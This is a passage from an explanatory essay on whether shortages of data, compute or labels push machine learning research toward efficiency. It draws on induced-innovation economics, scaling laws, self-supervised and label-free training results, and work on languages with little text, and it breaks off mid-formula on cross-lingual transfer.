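# Does scarcity of data, compute or labels steer machine learning research toward efficiency?

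## What scarcity could do to research, and how one could tell

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers need data to build a model. For a language model, the data is text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers also need compute, which means either the arithmetic used in training and experiments, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or the chips that do the arithmetic. Many tasks also require labels, which are answers or judgements that people attach to the examples, such as a radiologist's note that a scan shows a tumour.

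Data, compute and labels have each been scarce for some researchers, and it is an old idea that scarcity helps research because people who cannot buy more of something learn to use less of it. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained strong language models while US export controls, in force since October 2022, kept it from buying the most advanced AI chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the claim strongly, saying that hardware constraints "forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficiency-driven approaches". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) more mildly describes an "adjustment" to the controls. "Forced" is a causal claim, and it is hard to check because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done in the same years without the controls.

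### Who is short of what

Compute is the easiest input to count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. By the same count, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

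University researchers work on a much smaller scale. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), 35.9% used one or two and 11.7% used nine or more. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, used a median of four GPUs between 2022 and 2024.

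Shortages of data and labels are harder to measure on one scale because they depend on the task. A team working on a language with few speakers online starts with hardly any text. Labels run short wherever an expert has to supply them by the hour. The same laboratory can also have plenty of one input and little of another. The companies with the most chips, for example, are the most likely to use up all the good text.

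### What a shortage does to a model

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. The form that most later work starts from comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's laboratory DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. As *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives it, with the terms reordered:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

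L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers estimate the other five quantities (E, A, B, α and β) from many training runs. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the error added by training on a finite amount of text.

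Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute bill is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed bill, a larger model means less text and the other way round. Minimising L under that constraint gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and from it the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues found α and β to be about equal, which means that size and text should grow in proportion.

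In an invented example where α and β are both 1/3 and E is 1.7, a model with size and data penalties of 0.2 each has a loss of 2.1. Making the model and its training text eight times as large halves both penalties, because the cube root of eight is two, and lowers the loss to 1.9. This takes 64 times the compute. If there is no more text, the same 64-fold compute can only go into a larger model. The size penalty then drops to 0.05, but the data penalty stays at 0.2, so the loss is 1.95. Even an infinitely large model could not get the loss below 1.9.

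So a team that is short of text has a minimum error that a larger model alone cannot lower. It has to learn more from each token, borrow text from elsewhere or generate it, and it can use extra compute to do so. A team that is short of compute has plenty of text and can be selective about it. It needs faster arithmetic, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, or a better split between N and D. A method that suits one team can be useless to the other. For example, training on the same text many times is sensible when there is compute to spare, but usually wasteful when compute is scarce.

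The formula does not include labels. In the main phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a text, so the text already contains the answers and nobody has to add them.

An earlier fit of the formula, from OpenAI in 2020, favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. The later fit came from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts that it revealed many existing models were too large and had trained for too short a time. Correcting the split between model size and text gave a better model for the same compute, but required more text.

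Two measures distinguish savings in compute from savings in data. Compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method reaches some loss with 8 × 10^21 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10^21, the gain is 4. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a method needs to reach a given performance. If the old method needs 100 billion tokens and the new one needs 25 billion, the new one is four times as data-efficient.

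Data efficiency and compute-equivalent gain can move in opposite directions. Suppose the method that needs only 25 billion tokens saves data by training a larger model for longer, and takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP where the old method took 8 × 10^21. Its data efficiency is up fourfold, but its compute-equivalent gain is one half. This is substitution, the replacement of a scarce input with a plentiful one. It is a good response to a shortage of text but would be a bad response to a shortage of chips. Calling a method "efficient" therefore means little without naming the input it saves.

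### Induced innovation

The classic statement of the idea that scarcity steers invention comes from the economist John Hicks, who wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. The historian H. J. Habakkuk applied it in 1962 to the nineteenth-century United States, arguing that scarce labour pushed manufacturers to mechanise faster than their British rivals.

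Scarcity can also discourage innovation. When labour is scarce and expensive, firms make less profit and have fewer workers to use a new machine, so the machine is worth less to its inventor. Acemoglu (2010) points out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that this effect is the stronger one in the most commonly used macroeconomic models, so scarce labour slows technological progress in them. He then works out the conditions under which scarcity encourages innovation instead.

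In a simplified version, X is the supply of the scarce input, θ is the level of technology, G(X, θ) is the output that the two make possible together, and c(θ) is the cost of developing technology to that level. Inventors raise θ until one more step would add as much cost as output, that is, until ∂G/∂θ = c′(θ). When X shrinks, they go further if the next step in technology becomes worth more, and stop sooner if it becomes worth less. Which of these happens depends on the sign of ∂²G/∂X∂θ, which also measures how better technology changes the value of one more unit of X. If better technology makes an extra unit less valuable, scarcity encourages technological advances, and Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labour saving. If it makes an extra unit more valuable, scarcity discourages advances, and he calls the technology strongly labour complementary. The result also requires either a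 seller of technology with market power or spillovers between firms. Under perfect competition, firms already choose whatever maximises net output, so a shortage cannot induce an improvement on that.

Acemoglu writes about labour but notes that labour is not mathematically special, so the same condition is easy to apply to compute. A method that saves compute in the everyday sense can still fail the condition by being complementary to compute, because a laboratory that gets more out of each chip may want more chips.

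Suppose a laboratory's algorithms make its compute C φ times as effective. With N and D in balance, the loss it can still remove is proportional to (φC)^−γ, for some small positive γ. If the laboratory values every hundredth of loss equally, the cross-derivative is negative. Better algorithms move the laboratory to the flat part of the loss curve, where an extra chip reduces loss by less, and a chip shortage should spur work on algorithms. If value instead grows as the square root of φC, perhaps because a slightly better model wins most of the customers, the cross-derivative is positive and a chip shortage makes work on algorithms less worthwhile. Both assumptions are defensible, and the theory does not determine which is right.

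In machine learning, the cost of inventing, c(θ), depends on the supply of the scarce input, although the simple model assumes it does not. Researchers looking for better algorithms have to run experiments, and the experiments need chips. For that reason, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress. A chip shortage can raise both the reward for a method that uses less compute and the cost of finding one.

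### Cotton and energy

The cleanest historical test comes from a sudden shortage with an outside cause. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied British cotton mills during the American Civil War. In 1860 the mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. From 1861 the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and the mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, more dirt, and small seeds that clung to the plant. Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems: gins, which take out the seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the packed cotton; and the carding machines that remove dirt. If shortage directs invention, patents on these machines should have risen during the war while patents on other spinning machinery did not.

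British patents shifted toward machinery for Indian cotton during the American Civil War. In the 2014 manuscript of the study, Hanlon sorts patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of preparation and spinning machinery and compares the three types that mattered for Indian cotton with the other 19, before, during and after the war. Patents on the three rose by 1.127 log points relative to the rest, a factor of about 3.1. Their share of the total rose from 4–6% before the war to a peak of over 15% in 1863, and was back at 6% by 1867. With so few categories the result could be due to chance, so Hanlon repeated the estimate for all 1,540 ways of picking three types out of 22, and the actual three still stood out sharply. A far more conservative test gives a p-value of 0.044. The inventions also seem to have worked, as Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between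 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68.

But the inventors learned to spin with Indian cotton rather than with less American cotton, which was not quite what Hicks had in mind. In the theory that Hanlon tests, two forces decide where invention goes. A scarce input's high price draws inventors towards it, while an abundant input offers a larger market for machines. When the two inputs are good substitutes, the larger market has the stronger effect. Similarly, a shortage of text could lead to methods that need a lot of compute, or a shortage of labels to methods that need a lot of raw data, without making machine learning research more efficient in general.

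The mills' output also fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Hanlon found no matching rise in patents on weaving and finishing, or in patents across all other technologies.

Energy prices offer a slower and broader test. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how inventors responded to the oil shocks. The patents covered technologies that included new energy sources, such as solar, and ways to use less energy, such as recovering industrial waste heat. Popp related each technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications to energy prices and to the quality of existing knowledge, measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones.

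Popp (2003) reports in *Lessons From Patents* that, in the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices goes with a rise of about 3.5% in the share of patents for energy technologies (an elasticity of 0.354). More than half of the effect arrives within five years. Solar energy patents rose faster, from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since each discovery makes the next improvement harder to find. In the 1999 draft, Popp also suspected that some of the supply technologies in the first wave may have come "off the shelf", as existing ideas that high prices finally made worth selling. If so, some of what looks like invention in response to high prices was the adoption of existing ideas. A laboratory that loses access to chips could easily do the same,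 by searching the literature for tricks that nobody had bothered to use.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The two studies are good evidence that scarcity changes the direction of research, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total amount. Popp's outcome is a share of all patents, which can rise even if the total number doesn't. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes another case that was also measured as a share. The share of US patent applications related to remote work jumped during the covid pandemic. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied the direction and rate of innovation separately, using the air conditioners offered in the Sears catalogue over the years, and found that energy prices affected the direction but not the rate.

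*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites some evidence on the other side, a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those hit by export controls later spent more on research and filed more patents. That finding is only about the affected companies, however, and some of their spending may have gone to reinventing what they could no longer buy.

Scarcity can also change the direction of machine learning research without making it more efficient, because researchers who lack the resources for a topic can leave it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that as the gap in compute widened, academic-only teams became less common in the topics that need the most compute, especially foundation models. In the sample that Hao and colleagues collected, 13.3% of papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first phase in which a model learns from raw data, and 48.7% dealt with how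 models behave after training.

The third claim, and the one that matters most for policy, is that scarcity does not delay the frontier, meaning the most capable models and the laboratories that build them. This can be false even when research has changed direction and grown. Suppose a laboratory loses nine tenths of its compute and responds with a method whose compute-equivalent gain is 3. The research is good, but the laboratory now has only 30% of the effective compute it would have had with the old method and all its chips. The frontier might still come out ahead if laboratories with plenty of chips adopt the method and would not have found it soon afterwards. The evidence from cotton and energy patents does not bear on that possibility. Testing it would require an estimate of what the unconstrained laboratories would have done anyway.

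### Four explanations for a thrifty method

Suppose a group with few chips publishes a method that saves a lot of compute. The constraint may have caused it. It may also be that many constrained groups tried, and only the one that succeeded became known. Everyone may have been becoming more efficient at the time, or the group may have borrowed from richer ones. All four explanations can be partly true of the same method, so the useful question is usually how much each contributes.

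If scarcity led researchers to a method, the method should save the particular input that was short, and work on it should have begun after the shortage did. Groups under a tighter constraint should have taken it further. Richer groups with the same knowledge should have passed it over because it was not worth the effort for them. If rich laboratories instead adopt a method as soon as they read about it, it was useful to everyone, and the shortage explains at most who found it first. Ideally, researchers would study a shock like the one Hanlon studied, which few people saw coming, with records from before it and a comparison group that it did not affect. The chip controls are a less clean test because the shortage has no single start date. The United States tightened the controls in steps, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled chips and found workarounds through cloud services.

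Scarcity can appear to help research when failures go uncounted. If 100 poor groups each have a 2% chance of a striking result and five rich groups each have a 20% chance, the poor groups will produce two striking results on average and the rich groups one. Anyone who saw only those results would conclude that poverty helps, when it actually cuts a group's chances by a factor of ten. To avoid this mistake, one has to count every group that faced the constraint, and published papers are a bad source for that count because they leave out failed projects. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability held 84–90% of all reported capability but received only 27–32% of the citations. This is weak reassurance for groups with small budgets, because every paper in the sample had been accepted by a leading conference, and projects that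 ended for lack of chips were not included. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with rejected and withdrawn ones and found that greater access to GPUs went with higher acceptance rates. They also asked authors how many GPUs they had used. For 46.4% of the papers where they could compare, the first author reported more GPUs than the paper listed, and respondents suggested that the difference could be experiments they had left out.

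General progress is easier to allow for, at least roughly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that matches an eighteen-month-old rival on a fifth of the compute has only kept pace with general progress. The right comparison is with what unconstrained laboratories could do at the same time, and only savings beyond theirs might be due to scarcity. This comparison is difficult because the richest laboratories publish little about their own training costs, so a constrained group that publishes everything will look exceptional next to rivals that made the same savings but did not report them.

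Borrowing takes several forms. A group can use ideas from published papers, start from a model whose weights (the trained parameters) another laboratory has released, or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). Borrowing is very common. The most frequently used models in the papers Hao and colleagues surveyed are Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. To find out how much a method depends on borrowing, one can trace where its starting weights and training data came from, then try to reproduce the result without them. It also helps to count the compute used to train the borrowed model. If a method takes 10^21 FLOP but starts from a model that took 10^24, then 10^21 is the right figure for a group that can download that model, but the figure is a thousand times larger for a world in which nobody could afford to train it.

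## Scarce labels and the move to learning without them

In the early 2010s the most successful machine learning was supervised. Training adjusted a model's parameters when the label it predicted for an input differed from the label a person had supplied. The best-known collection of labelled pictures was ImageNet, which *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) puts at up to 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories. Most researchers used the smaller set from its yearly contest, which had about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A deep neural network won that contest by a wide margin in 2012, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts, and deep learning soon took over the field.

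ImageNet's builders collected candidate pictures for each category and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check them, with several workers voting on each picture. The labels were good. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a check of 1,500 contest images found five errors.

The labels were also cheaper than one might expect. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated the labelling and paid $1.50 for a task of 480 candidate images. Amazon's 20% fee came to $4,060.80, which implies about $20,300 in pay and 6.5 million candidates. With the fee, that is roughly two cents for each image in the contest set. But these labels only name the object, and a new task usually needed a new set of labels. The same paper estimates that a category label takes 1.13 seconds of work per image, while an outline of the object takes about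 80 seconds. For COCO, a collection with 2.5 million labelled objects, asking workers about all 91 categories one by one would have been "prohibitively expensive", according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), so its builders asked about broad groups such as animals before asking about specific categories.

### Answers that come with the data

Self-supervised learning on text needs no human labels, because the words the model learns to predict are already in the text. OpenAI's first GPT (2018) learned to predict the next word in several thousand books. Google's BERT, from later that year, learned to fill in hidden words, about 15% of the total, from the words on both sides. Researchers then fine-tuned both models, which means they trained them briefly on labelled examples of a particular task. Both needed far fewer of these examples than a model trained from scratch.

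During pre-training, BERT went through 3.3 billion words about forty times. Researchers then fine-tuned it on SQuAD, a standard reading test with about 100,000 labelled questions. In 2020, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning.

For images, researchers had to find another puzzle. In contrastive learning, the method behind Google's SimCLR (2020), a program makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. A network turns every copy into a list of numbers, z, and learns to give copies of the same photograph similar lists. For copy i with partner j, the loss is

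ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim measures how similar two lists are and τ sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses. The loss is low when the partner is much more similar to copy i than anything else in the batch. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, the network has to pick out one partner among 8,191 other copies. To do that it has to register what is in the picture, since the crop and the colours differ.

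In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) hid most of the contest set's labels to test SimCLRv2, an improved version of SimCLR. Learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning. The table shows the share of test images each network classified correctly.

| Network and training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
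|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 12.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50 after SimCLRv2 pre-training | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Largest network after SimCLRv2 pre-training | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 distilled from a larger network | 73.9% | 77.5% | – |

One per cent of the labels is 12,811. For the last row, the large network labelled the remaining images for the small one.

This substitutes computation for labels on a large scale. Pre-training ran for 800 epochs with two copies of each photograph, compared with 90 epochs for ordinary supervised training, so a network of the same size processed about 18 times as many images. The largest network also had 33 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues report that making the network ten times larger let it reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the labels.

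OpenAI's CLIP (2021) used captions that people had already written for other reasons as its labels. It trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, learning which caption belonged to which image. It classified a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. But it went through its own collection 32 times, so it processed 12.8 billion images in total, about 110 times as many as ResNet-50 processes in 90 epochs.

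### Human judgement after pre-training

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue a text, but a likely continuation is often not a helpful answer, so labels became necessary again after pre-training. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Because the reward model can score any number of new answers, a limited set of human judgements can guide training on many more answers than people ranked.

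People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A modest number of labels replaced a great deal of compute, the reverse of what happened with SimCLRv2.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human rankings of harmlessness with AI feedback but kept human rankings of helpfulness. A model compared two answers against a short list of written principles, and its choices were used to train the reward model. AI feedback is cheap, but the judge can be wrong in systematic ways. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, roughly what guessing would give. With a written scoring guide, it rose to between 64% and 84%. So AI feedback still seems to depend on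 somebody specifying what a good answer is, even if nobody ranks the answers.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result as the reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program gives 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

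This needs no worked solutions and no reward model, but someone still has to supply a correct answer to each problem. Ding (2026) points out in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that such answers are expensive and get harder to obtain as models approach expert level.

### One example, or none

In 2025 several groups tested how few answers a model needs in training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included that one. Training on a different single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, raised the score to 72.8%, even though the problem's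 reference answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7).

Training on the single example required a lot of sampling. Each step drew 1,024 answers, and the best MATH500 score came after 1,940 steps, so the model generated about 2 million answers to one question. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million answers. Wang and colleagues had also ranked the examples by first training on all 1,209 problems, although most of the other examples they tried individually added at least 28 points.

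Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models without reference answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer served as the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. It had trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and 80 passes over the 30 questions, at 64 answers each, come to about 154,000 sampled answers. Other model families often gained less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 4.6% to 10.0%.

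*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written questions as well. In this system, one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. For example, it might propose a program and an input, then have to predict the output, which a computer finds by running the program. The model's reward for proposing a puzzle is one minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never solves it, so a puzzle it solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875. The trained model scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models that had used tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. The gain from training also grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

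Results from 2026 go further in the same direction. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single synthetic problem, designed to combine several subjects, improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than training on larger datasets did. *SQL-Zero* (2026) directly compares training with and without human labels on the task of turning questions into database queries. Self-play without labels beat training on 8,390 human-written question-query pairs over the same databases by 1.8 to 3.4 points. These were single training runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Many of the human examples may have been too easy or too hard for the model, in which case the advantage came from choosing exercises of more suitable difficulty.

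### What the gains were made of

Soon after the first of these results, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 when incorrect answers were rewarded and 29.1 with correct rewards. On the same model, they measured gains of 26.0 points from one example and 27.1 from majority voting, so much of either gain could have come without any information about which answers were right. Random rewards often had no effect on Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an openly documented American model.

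Some of the gain comes from formatting. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their model only for presenting an answer in a readable form, whether or not the answer was correct, it reached 65.4%. That is a gain of 29.4 points, compared with 36.8 from the sail problem. The remaining 7.4 points are better evidence of improved reasoning, but a gain of that size is much less surprising.

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the training algorithm's limit on each update, which in practice favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason by writing code without running it, and training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

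Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains from spurious rewards to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer test, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, and on those only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a bad test for Qwen, but leakage may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) models how spurious rewards can help even without leakage, and a review from October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

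On either account, the model could already do much of what it seemed to learn. A single example was enough because of the extensive pre-training, which for the Qwen family used up to 36 trillion tokens, according to Wu and colleagues. These experiments are evidence of how few labels it takes to bring out an ability the model already has, but they provide little evidence of how many it takes to create one.

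Label-free training also breaks down when scaled up. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of letting a model reward itself. Majority voting at first matched training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the model's own reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its answers switched between right and wrong on only three. On the rest, training made it more confident in the answers it already favored. With majority voting, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable throughout the test, while training on 512 or more always failed.

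Ding explains why more problems make matters worse. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives one of them with probability p, and three samples vote. The average push towards that answer is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Left alone, each problem therefore settles on its initial majority answer. But the problems share parameters, and some of these shift every answer the same way, for instance towards a favourite number. With N problems, each one's own preference gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared bias collects a push from all of them. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems,

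N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where λ is how strongly the shared parameters move each answer, δ is the size of the random bias at the start, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. Past that number the model ends up giving the same answer to everything, and the vote is unanimous. In a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction and caused it again by putting the direction back. The formula is only a rough guide for real language models, whose shared parameters change during training.

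True labels help to prevent this. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that obtaining correct answers for problems where the vote was wrong made collapse much less severe, although the best-performing rule for choosing problems required knowing in advance which ones those were. Checking answers with a program also helps, but only for some tasks. A survey by Yu and colleagues found that self-play research is concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check answers.

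### Did the shortage cause these methods?

Researchers do cite scarce labels as a reason to learn without them. The paper that introduced GPT contrasts abundant unlabelled text with scarce labelled data. Zuo and colleagues call large-scale annotation increasingly impractical, Zhao and colleagues cite the scarcity of good human examples, and He and colleagues cite the human effort required. These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a paper's introduction has to name a problem that its method solves.

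A shortage of labels does not explain well who did this work. BERT and SimCLRv2 came from Google, and GPT and CLIP from OpenAI. If the shortage had been the cause, the groups least able to buy labels should have made the most progress. The shortage in the SimCLRv2 experiments was also artificial. Google's researchers used 128 of the company's specialised chips to avoid using labels that already existed and would have cost about $24,000 to make again at the rates in *Neglected Free Lunch*.

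Labels were still scarce for these companies relative to everything else they had. At two cents each, labels for every token in GPT-3's training data would have cost $6 billion, and it is hard to think what those labels would have been. Hicks's hypothesis is about relative prices. Compute became cheaper and the web supplied more text, so human work became expensive by comparison, even though labels did not suddenly become rarer in 2018. Invention went towards the plentiful input, as in Hanlon's example of cotton machinery.

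Cheap compute and web text would probably have led someone to train large language models even if labels had been free, because the next word carries information about almost everything people write about. Claude Shannon was already estimating in 1951 how well people could predict the next letter of English text, and speech recognition systems used next-word prediction for decades before GPT.

The case that scarcity mattered is stronger in computer vision. Geoffrey Hinton and others were pre-training deep networks without labels in 2006, and interest faded after ImageNet made supervised training work so well, so people seem to have worked on the problem less when they had labels. The case is strongest for majority voting, which would be pointless for anyone who had the answers. Checkable rewards are an intermediate case, because they also give a more exact signal than a reward model and take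 less compute.

The methods with the weakest evidence of an origin in scarcity have had the most influence on frontier models. Every leading language model is first trained to predict the next word. He and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 as models that made large gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and all three used the supervised kind, which checks outputs against true answers. The one-example and majority-vote results come from models of at most 32 billion parameters. The collapse that He and colleagues found is also a good reason for large laboratories to keep paying for true answers.

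## Languages with little text

Learning without labels needs a lot of raw text, and most languages do not have it. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages by how many labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages they had. Seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, had plenty of both. Another 2,191, or 88% of the total, had almost none of either, although about a billion people speak them. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 10.7 GB of Wikipedia text in English, 108 MB in Hausa and 1.1 MB in Tigrinya.

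The languages with the fewest models and datasets are falling further behind, so a shortage is not enough to attract research. A newer count, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), tracked the models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, across 6,003 languages from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 new models a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four. The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation between languages that have at least one model. Breton, with 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. Official status seems to matter a lot, since nearly all of the 116 languages with the most models are official languages of a state or an international body. These figures measure effort rather than how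 well the models work.

### Making more translated text

Much of the research on these languages is about translation, which needs parallel text (sentences paired with their translations, which act as labels). *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, found that translation quality improves clearly once a language has about 40,000 pairs, roughly the Bible plus one other source, and again at about a million. Many languages have no parallel text except the Bible, and some do not have that.

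Back-translation makes new sentence pairs from text in a single language. To improve English-to-German translation, researchers first train a German-to-English model on the pairs they have. They use it to translate a large amount of ordinary German text into English, then add the resulting pairs to the real ones and train the English-to-German model on everything. The translation mistakes are all on the English side, so the model still learns to write German from sentences that people wrote.

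Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) introduced back-translation in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. It raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German and by 2.1 to 3.4 points from Turkish to English, a pair with much less parallel text. The method therefore helped the pair with more parallel text at least as much. Older statistical systems already had a way to use single-language text, and Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, describe back-translation as the best option for developers of the neural systems that replaced them. Almost every language has far more ordinary text than translated text, so nearly all developers had a reason to use back-translation.

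Back-translation also works better for languages that already have a decent translation model. Alastruey and colleagues varied the share of back-translated text in training and scored the results with chrF++, a measure similar to BLEU that also compares sequences of letters. For translation into English from languages with ample parallel text, the score kept rising up to a 75% share, the highest they tried, where the gain was 3.8 points. For the languages with the least parallel text, the gain peaked at 2.9 points with a 20% share and fell to 1.7 at 75%.

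Mining is the other way to get more pairs. A network gives similar lists of numbers to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language, much as SimCLR does with copies of a photograph. A program then searches the web for close matches and keeps them as probable translations. Meta used mining on a large scale for NLLB-200 (2022), which translates between 200 languages and has 54 billion parameters in its largest version. Meta also paid professionals to translate 6,000 sentences into each of 44 languages, and released a test set, FLORES-200, that became the standard.

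Mining can only find translations that exist. Alastruey and colleagues mined for their much longer list of languages and found about 100,000 sentences in 60 languages. Adding these sentences raised the average score for translation into English by less than 0.1 points.

### Borrowing from larger languages

A model trained on Spanish needs less Catalan than one that starts from nothing, because the two share words and grammar. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their scaling law keeps the form of Hoffmann's but replaces the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number:

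D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other)

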